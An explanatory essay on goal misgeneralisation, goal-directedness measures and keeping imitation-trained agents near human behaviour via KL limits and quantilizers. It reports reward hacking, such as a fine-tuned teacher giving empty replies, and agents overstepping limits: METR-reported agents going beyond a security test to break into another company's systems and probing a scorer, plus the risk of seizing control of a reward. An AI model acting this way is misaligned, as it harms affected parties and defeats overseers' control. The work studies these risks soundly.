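4. A computation that selects actions because they lead to a goal is goal-seeking, whoever had the goal first.

The third step is the weakest, because rules such as "turn towards the nearest tree" and "jump when something blocks the way" would predict much of what players do without working out the results of any action. The cloning loss averages over millions of moments, and few of them require a plan. Such rules will fail more often as the required accuracy rises, so the argument is stronger for a very good imitator than for VPT.

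Even if the network seeks the goal only while predicting a player who has it, as someone could object to the fourth step, the effect on others is much the same. If the network simulates a player who burns down houses, the house in the game still burns down. The two arguments are compatible, since a network without a lasting goal can still seek one for the length of an episode.

### A measure of goal-directedness

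*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

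The calculation needs a model of how something that pursues a goal behaves, including something that pursues it badly. Let *U* be a number that is higher when the goal is better satisfied. For a single choice among *n* actions in situation *s*, the model and the measure are

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,\,s]}, \qquad \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

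The number β represents competence. At β = 0, the model chooses actions at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more often. The model's policy is the most random of all policies that achieve the same average *U*, so using it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its average *U*. The measure uses the β that best predicts the agent's real behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives the same 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the log ½ = −0.69 for a random guess.

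| Chance of going towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is also responding to where the cheese is, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give such behaviour a negative sign.

Multiplying *U* by a constant provably does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A system also provably scores zero for anything it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of choices the system makes, since a longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

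The measure also helps with the dispute about simulated players. The agent beside a tree in the earlier example cut wood in about 300 of 1,000 episodes and explored in the rest. If we treat this as a single choice made once per episode, the best prediction from one fixed goal scores only 0.08 out of a possible 0.69. Within an episode, though, the agent's later actions are quite predictable from the goal it has settled into, so each run looks strongly goal-directed even though the policy as a whole is only weakly so.

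When testing what a prompted agent is trying to do, the goal under test has to include the prompt. Suppose an agent always goes to the tree when asked for wood and to the lake when asked to swim, and users ask for each equally often. *U* scores zero if it depends only on where the agent ends up, but the full 0.69 if it depends on whether the agent went where the prompt asked. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about goal-conditioned agents in general.

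When nobody knows which goal to test, the program can search a class of goals and report the highest score. The class must not be too flexible. If it included goals like "press exactly these keys", any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score, because it would perfectly pursue one of those goals. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over results, such as positions in a grid, rather than over actions.

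In one experiment, an agent crosses a small grid with a cliff along one edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The researchers enlarged the target from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. Measured goal-directedness towards the target fell as the target grew, because many policies can reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when they searched over unknown goals instead. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its behaviour better than the reward it had been given.

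An intermediate step can also look like the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a later result only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the result. For example, if an agent can get diamonds only through the items it is carrying after five minutes, we cannot use the measure to tell whether it is aiming for the diamonds or for those items.

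The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough, and it may take too much computation for a game as large as Minecraft. The score also covers only the situations in the test, so two goals that call for the same actions in all of them predict the agent equally well.

### The coin that was always at the end

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a skilled agent pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

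Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level, so the agent has to learn how to play and cannot memorise a route. The character starts at the left, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only way to earn points was to touch the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level.

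The researchers then put the coin at random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end. But it generally ignored the coin, so "move right" predicted its behaviour better than "get the coin".

The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, an agent that ran right and an agent that looked for the coin both earned 10 points. The reward therefore couldn't favour one goal over the other, and the outcome depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Running right doesn't require recognising coins, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such simple stand-ins when they are available.

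When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and a larger share helped further. A small share is probably enough because the other levels reward both goals equally, so they don't counteract the levels that reward only the intended one.

Replications support this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reproduced the failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It then let a second agent continue learning on levels with moved coins, without telling it which actions earned a reward, and reports that this agent generalised correctly. That approach needs access to the new situations, which developers may not have before they release an agent.

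In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed more variety in training. They trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

A third game had keys and chests, and rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth finding another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

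Langosco and colleagues also checked whether "move right" accurately described the CoinRun agent's goal. The agent could have been aiming for the end wall, since the two goals again lead to the same place. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs where it got that far.

The output of the network's value function, which predicts reward, was highest just before the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The agent's actions and its reward estimates therefore pointed to different goals, neither of them the coin. Someone who used only the estimates to predict the agent's behavior would have been wrong.

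One formal test separates misdirected skill from lack of skill. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed responses with no goal. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. Both agents score badly, but only the first is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

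### Did VPT resist a new goal?

In 2025, a small research team tried to give VPT new goals and concluded that it might contain a hidden goal. The team started with weights from OpenAI's diamond-pickaxe work and used a KL term to preserve the model's existing skills.

One experiment rewarded exploration and survival. The agent gained 2 points for each new patch of ground, 100 for each new type of landscape and a tiny amount for every step it stayed alive. It lost points for taking damage and 300 for dying. Most episodes began at night, when monsters appear, because an agent that died at night and restarted by day would get little practice in the dark. The team reports that the agent learned to explore, avoid hazards and behave differently at night, but gives no detailed measurements.

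Another experiment tried and failed to train the agent to obtain an iron sword, using five phases that each rewarded different materials. With every setting the team tried, the agent either kept to its earlier behaviour or ended up wandering at random. The team suggests that VPT had acquired an internal objective of imitating its earlier behaviour, which overrode the new rewards. They relate this to mesa-optimisation, the idea that a trained network may itself search for actions that serve a goal of its own.

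The survival experiment counts against this. An inherited objective strong enough to override a reward for iron should also have interfered with a reward for exploring. The more obvious difference is that an agent earns exploration rewards by walking, but earns a sword reward only after a long series of correct steps.

Short training could also explain the failure. The team reports 10,000 game steps per phase, with ten games running at once. If that was all the training in each phase, the five phases total about seven hours of play, compared with 233,000 hours in OpenAI's fine-tuning.

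The two kinds of failure also resemble what Baker and colleagues saw when the KL coefficient was too high or too low. The team had deliberately made its rewards large to override old habits, and large rewards would make damaging updates more likely. If the agent started with the skills of OpenAI's best version, which made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, it should have earned many of the rewards for materials right away. Its lack of progress would then suggest that its skills had been damaged or that the setup was faulty.

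The penalties may have been such a fault. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 for dying. With OpenAI's discount of 0.999 per step, an agent that lived indefinitely without finding anything would lose a discounted total of 0.1/0.001 = 100 points. If death ended the episode, an agent that expected no other reward would lose less by dying at once.

Finally, earlier fine-tuning narrows a policy's behavior. OpenAI rewarded its agent for pickaxes but not for swords, so the agent may hardly ever have tried to make a sword. The team gives the same explanation for a third experiment, in which an agent rewarded for collecting items gathered them well but never learned to eat or take shelter.

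Each explanation predicts a different result if the experiment changes:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards too rare | Start the agent at a crafting table with the materials for a sword | It soon learns to make swords |
| Training too short | Continue for many thousands of episodes | Progress appears later |
| Forgetting | Test the old skills after every phase | They have declined |
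| Narrowed policy | Repeat the training from the base agent | The base agent learns more easily |
| Inherited goal | Place diamonds on the surface in plain view | The agent takes them, even when only swords earn a reward |

The most informative experiment would be to start both the base agent and the fine-tuned one beside the crafting table. This would make the reward frequent, require few old skills and compare the starting policies directly. If the fine-tuned agent still didn't make swords after long training, the surface diamonds would help distinguish a goal from a habit. An agent with a habit would dig down as usual, while one seeking diamonds would pick up those in front of it.

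A policy that training has failed to change will behave as it did before, whether or not it has the goal of imitating its earlier behaviour. "Imitate earlier behaviour" is therefore a poor candidate for the agent's goal unless it predicts something besides unchanged behaviour.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

If a network represents a goal, researchers should be able to change that goal. In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to solve mazes. They found evidence that it represented a feature that only partly matched the true goal, and that this caused its goal misgeneralisation. Changing the representation altered where the agent went.

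A later attempt on a more varied game was less successful. The researcher trained a network of about five million weights for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent had to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe could detect the agent's current goal, adding the matching pattern to the network's activity might change that goal.

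The probes predicted the agent's candidate goals accurately, but so did probes that received only the game's current state. An agent standing beside coal with a pickaxe, for example, is probably about to mine the coal. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the network stored a goal, and adding the patterns did not redirect the agent. The network may still have represented a goal in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

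Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transferred some of the changed weights into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original perform as well as the fine-tuned copy.

The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, such as a stronger tendency to gather coal when it is nearby. There was no sign of a general planner that would pursue any goal put into it. The experiment shows that changing the goal can take only a small change to the weights. But each edit required a copy of the network that had already trained on the new goal, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can write a new goal into the network directly.

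Other agents may differ. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues found a network that had learned to plan many steps ahead, searching both forwards from its situation and backwards from the goal, although nobody had built a planner into it. However, all these agents learned from rewards, so they are little evidence of whether a network cloned from human play would contain the same mechanisms.

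### Inferring a goal from imitation

Researchers can also work backwards from behaviour by comparing it with examples of people or agents pursuing known goals. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, do this with behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods. They train one policy for each possible goal. When they observe part of a new path, they compare its actions with those that each policy would have taken, and choose the goal whose policy comes closest. The score for goal *g* is

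$$\text{score}(g) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

where *a*_t is the observed action and π_g(s_t) is the policy's action in the same state.

Most earlier methods assume that the observed agent takes a nearly optimal route. Elhadad and colleagues describe someone who could walk to a grocery store by going east and then north, or north and then east through a park. Both routes take equally long, but this person always chooses the park. If they set off east one morning, they are probably going to work. A method based only on route length would miss this, while a policy cloned from the person's earlier walks would have learned the preference.

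In a grid version of this example, all three imitation methods identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of a path. A method based on learned action values did no better than chance. Its advantage returned when the observed agents took the shortest route. The table gives scores with six possible goals, where 1 is perfect:

| Observed behaviour | Share of path seen | Action values | Cloned policies |
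|---|---|---|---|
| With needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| With needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest route | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Shortest route | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The results varied considerably between tasks, and each figure is an average over only ten of them. Cloning also needed only about five seconds of training per goal and seven example paths.

The method can only choose from the goals on its list. If the list for CoinRun contained "get the coin" and "avoid monsters" but not "move right", it would give a wrong answer for an agent that had learned to move right. Adding "move right" would not help on the training levels, because a policy that seeks the coin and one that moves right take the same path there and would receive the same score. Elhadad and colleagues also assume that the environment does not change and that examples of every goal are available, but nobody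 would have thought to collect examples of a goal they did not expect the agent to have.

### When agents write out their reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can provide further evidence of what they are trying to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In July, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task in a security test and broke into another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing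 the answers. METR cautions that its data were incomplete and that it used often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would pursue the same aim in a different situation, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

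## Whether staying close to human play keeps the agent safe

Developers who can't tell which goal an agent has learned might still limit the harm it does by keeping its behaviour close to that of the people it copied. The argument has three premises:

1. People rarely do catastrophic things.
2. The base agent copies people, so it rarely does them either.
3. A policy that stays near the base agent will also rarely do them.

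If the argument is right, staying close to human play protects against a badly chosen reward. An agent rewarded for collecting planks might get the most reward by tearing down a village, but an agent that stays close to human play would tear down villages only about as often as people do.

### Careless and malicious players

Little is at stake in a game, so people do things in games that they would not do elsewhere. Some burn down houses for fun. VPT's base agent takes items from village chests because the players it learned from did. The classifier that filtered VPT's web videos did not screen out destructive play. Nobody seems to have published a count of destructive acts in such recordings, so it is unclear how rare they are.

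An agent also plays far more than any person. If people do something once in 160,000 episodes, an agent that copied them exactly would do it about nine times in 1.4 million episodes, the number in VPT's fine-tuning.

A prompt can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose one player in 1,000 burns down a house, and a user prompts the agent with a clip that is 5,000 times as likely to come from such a player as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of arson rises from 0.1% to 83%. A vague caption that is only 2.25 times as likely to come from such a player, as in the pickaxe example, would raise it to 0.2%, but adding guidance of strength 5 would raise it to 11%. Techniques that make an agent follow prompts more closely do so for malicious users too.

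Well-meant prompts can go wrong too. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers asking a language model to continue the words of a good person who wants to accomplish a task. Someone who wrongly believes they are good would also fit that description. Asking for an extremely capable person increases the danger, and selecting for even better results might lead the model to imitate something nonhuman, such as a deceptive AI. In a game, an agent asked for an exceptional score might copy players who cheated.

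### Situations that no player met

The base agent can also do things that no player would do. Suppose players have passed a lever *n* times and never pulled it. An imitator that initially considers every rate of pulling equally plausible will estimate the probability that the next player pulls it as 1/(*n* + 2). This is 0.1% after 998 passes, 10% after eight, and 50% if no player ever met a lever.

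This caution makes sense for a predictor. The cloning loss is infinite if a player takes an action the network gave zero probability, so training discourages the network from giving any action zero probability. But when the network acts on its own predictions, it will sometimes pull a lever that no player would have pulled.

The KL divergence shows the same problem. Cloning makes KL(people ‖ base) small, so the base agent gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but this does not limit what else the base agent does. If people never pull the lever and the base agent pulls it 1% of the time, KL(people ‖ base) is only 0.01, but KL(base ‖ people) is infinite. A fine-tuned policy could match the base agent exactly and still do something people never do.

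### Choosing at random from the better human actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that improves on human behaviour while limiting how far it departs from that behaviour. It ranks the actions people might take by how well they serve its goal, then chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, weighting each action by how often people take it.

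Let γ(a) be the probability that a person takes action *a*, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the harm the action causes, which is never negative. The selected actions make up a fraction *q* of human behaviour. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by 1/*q*, and every other action gets zero. So Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/*q*, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

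With *q* = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the human level. Suppose one human plan in a million burns down the village, causing 1,000 units of damage, and a faulty score ranks that plan first. People cause 0.001 units on average. The quantilizer chooses the plan once in 10,000 attempts and causes 0.1 units on average, while an optimiser chooses it every time and causes 1,000. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

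Developers can get the same guarantee by sampling 100 attempts from a clone and keeping the best, because any given attempt is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 samples as in one. In the earlier front-wall example, choosing the best of 100 attempts came close to this limit, raising the share of lone front walls from 0.1% to 10%.

The guarantee applies to one choice at a time. With *q* = 0.01, a harmful action can become up to 100 times as likely, so if an agent quantilizes two choices separately, a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. After thousands of choices, the limit is too high to offer any real protection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the overall factor at 100, a Minecraft agent would have to rank whole episodes rather than single keypresses.

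Human play itself must also do little harm. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the guarantee fails if the harm an action can do has no upper limit, and the essay's author doubts that useful limits exist. The essay also argues that as a quantilizer becomes more capable than the model it samples from, it becomes more dangerous to the same extent. Another commenter replies that a quantilizer should instead be compared with an agent that optimises without that restriction. On that view, quantilizing is worthwhile when human behaviour is safe and the task needs only mild selection.

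### How small departures add up

Reward fine-tuning usually uses a KL term to keep the policy near the base agent. The total KL divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each action, so a limit that looks strict for one action can allow a large change overall. Taking an action 52% of the time instead of 50% is a divergence of about 0.001 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Over 12,000 actions, the length of an episode in VPT's fine-tuning, 0.001 nats per action adds up to 12 nats.

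Let *E* be something the base agent does in a share P(E) of its episodes, and assume that whether it happens depends only on the agent's actions. A new policy could play exactly as the base agent does in those episodes and never in any other way. Each of those episodes would become 1/P(E) times as likely, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \log\frac{1}{P(E)}$$

This equals 12 when P(E) is *e*^(−12), or about 1 in 160,000. An agent allowed 12 nats could therefore do in every episode something that people do in about one episode in 160,000. If the limit of 0.001 nats is an average, the agent could also use most of its allowance on a few decisive actions.

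A KL limit is also weaker than a quantilizer that departs from human behaviour by the same amount. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. It limits how much more likely any action can become, whereas a KL limit restricts only an average of the logarithms. The table shows how likely each constraint would let an agent make something that people do once in a million episodes:

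| Constraint | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour as people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL(new ‖ base) of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| KL(new ‖ base) of at most 12 nats | 89% |

VPT's reversed KL penalty barely discourages new behaviour. If the base model does something in one episode in a million and the new agent does it in half of all episodes, KL(base ‖ new) rises by only 0.69 nats.

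Developers often penalize departures from human play instead of setting a fixed limit on them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) notes that the usual penalty leads to a policy that reweights the base policy's probabilities exponentially by reward. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, an action that people take once in a million times becomes more likely than not if its reward is 2.8 higher than that of every alternative.

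### Why an imitator's uncertainty weakens the limit

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that keeping an agent close to even a very good imitator can fail to keep it safe. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the recordings. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator then increases the weight of programs that predict the recordings well.

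The proof can be illustrated with a Minecraft agent:

1. Choose an event that has never happened but is easy to describe, such as a player holding exactly 1,000 torches.
2. For every program that predicts the players, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until this event and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The recordings fit both programs equally well because the event has never happened. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
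4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives at least this share of its weight to reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that behaves this way has a total KL divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats from the imitator, however long it continues.

The extra length Δ covers descriptions of the event, the reward and the target score, plus code to search for a good policy. It doesn't depend on how careful the recorded people were. It counts against the agent only once, when the agent switches to the new behaviour. If the reward is faulty and the agent is capable enough, getting near-maximal reward may involve taking control of the reward itself.

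More recordings help very little, because there is always a simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A limit per action becomes weaker the longer the agent runs, because the total allowance grows with each action. A total of 12 nats covers about 17 extra bits, which is surely too little for a program that searches for a policy. But at 0.001 nats per action, an agent that played for a million actions, about 14 hours of Minecraft, would have 1,000 nats, enough to cover about 1,440 bits.

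### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral. The teacher earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive.

An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed the network so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget.

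With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier counted an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them, much as VPT's early clones stayed idle once they had stopped. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less consistently.

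GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the conversations and rated the unmodified teacher's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

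A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do only once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from people than from Mixtral. But this is their judgement rather than a measured rate, and Mixtral's training data may also contain blank forms and broken transcripts.

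No real agent uses Solomonoff induction, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that their language model and training were too weak to show the full failure. Silence was a simple strategy regardless of its reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. A real network might also generalise from thousands of careful players and give reckless behaviour almost no probability in a new situation. That would make it a better anchor than the theorem assumes, but developers would need a way to check that it had generalised like this.

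### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent to a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it copies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. In this invented example, there are three plausible models of what a player beside a tree will do:

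| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the tree | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Walk on | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Set fire to the tree | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

If one of the models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. If people never set fire to trees, no policy within the limit will either.

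The set of models must include the correct one. In theory, a broad enough set will contain it with high probability, and the agent will need help less and less often, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Developers could train several networks and compare them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the networks may all miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may limit the agent's capabilities.

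### When a robot needs an anchor

Staying close to the base agent also limits performance when the base agent is bad at the task. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) studied a cloned robot policy that succeeded in 10.4% of attempts at eight new tasks. After training with a reward, the robot succeeded in 74.9%.

They left the cloned policy unchanged. It turns random numbers into movements, so they trained a small steering module to choose those numbers. In some experiments they trained the module inside a world model, a network that predicts what would happen, and a second network judged whether the predicted attempt succeeded. In others, they trained it in the test environment itself, a simulator that reported success directly.

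Tharwat and colleagues penalised departures from the cloned policy's usual movements only when the reward came from the world model. The module could exploit the world model's prediction errors, for example by finding a movement that opens an imagined drawer but not a real one. In one task, reducing the penalty to a tenth of its normal strength led to poor performance outside the world model. When the environment supplied the reward, the researchers set the penalty to zero because they saw nothing for the module to exploit. A separate KL term protected earlier skills in both cases.

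This is sensible if the only concern is a false report of success. But a correct report can still omit something the user cares about. If the reward depends only on whether a drawer is open, a robot can earn it while knocking a glass off the table. Even without the penalty, the steering module could produce only movements the cloned policy could generate, which also kept it close to the demonstrations, though more loosely.

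### Prompting and fine-tuning as means of control

Human data cannot by themselves guarantee good behaviour, so it matters who can direct the agent and how easily they can correct it. Prompting and reward fine-tuning differ in several ways:

| | Prompting | Reward fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The user changes the prompt | The developer restores saved weights or retrains |
| Inspection | People can read the prompt, but not how the network interprets it | People can read a reward program, but not the goal in the weights |
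| Scope | Usually one task or run | Every run, with possible effects on other skills |
| Misuse | Possible for anyone who can give instructions | Requires access to the weights and the means to train them |

Prompts are easier to reverse than weight changes because they leave the weights the same. Changing the weights can do a lot of damage. When Tharwat and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy on eight tasks in sequence, using small sets of added weights, its average success rate fell from 63.7% to 11.7%. With the steering module and rehearsal of earlier tasks, it rose to 74.8%. Turning the module off restores the original policy, so steering is as reversible as a prompt, but a reward shapes the module's behaviour.

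A supervisor can't be sure what an agent will do just by inspecting the goal or reward it was given. Someone who watches the clip of a person punching a cow that a user gave STEVE-1 can't tell from it that the agent may punch some other animal. Anyone can read the code that rewarded VPT for a diamond pickaxe, but an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach, which is called goal misgeneralisation, so reading the code isn't enough to tell which goal VPT learned. If a neural network supplies the reward instead of code, it is also hard to tell what is being rewarded.

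Prompting is better when tasks change often and the developer trusts the user. The same Minecraft agent can collect dirt and then build a tower, and a user who sees it dig in the wrong place can stop it immediately. A prompt is also easy to restrict to one job. But a prompt provides little control if the agent follows its habits instead, and prohibitions are especially unreliable.

Fine-tuning is better for a behaviour that should hold no matter who uses the agent. A robot handing someone a knife, for example, should always offer the handle without being asked. If the agent takes no prompts, a malicious user can't redirect it with one, and the developer can test one fixed objective over thousands of episodes. An agent that accepts any sentence or clip has far more possible behaviours to test.

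Developers can combine fine-tuning and prompting by training an agent to obey standing rules and letting users choose tasks within them. They then need to test whether prompts can override those rules. Fine-tuning also gives the developer more power to misuse the agent. A harmful objective trained into the weights would affect every copy, and users couldn't discover it by reading a prompt. If the developer publishes the weights, others can retrain the agent too, although the attempt to teach VPT to make an iron sword shows that this can be difficult.
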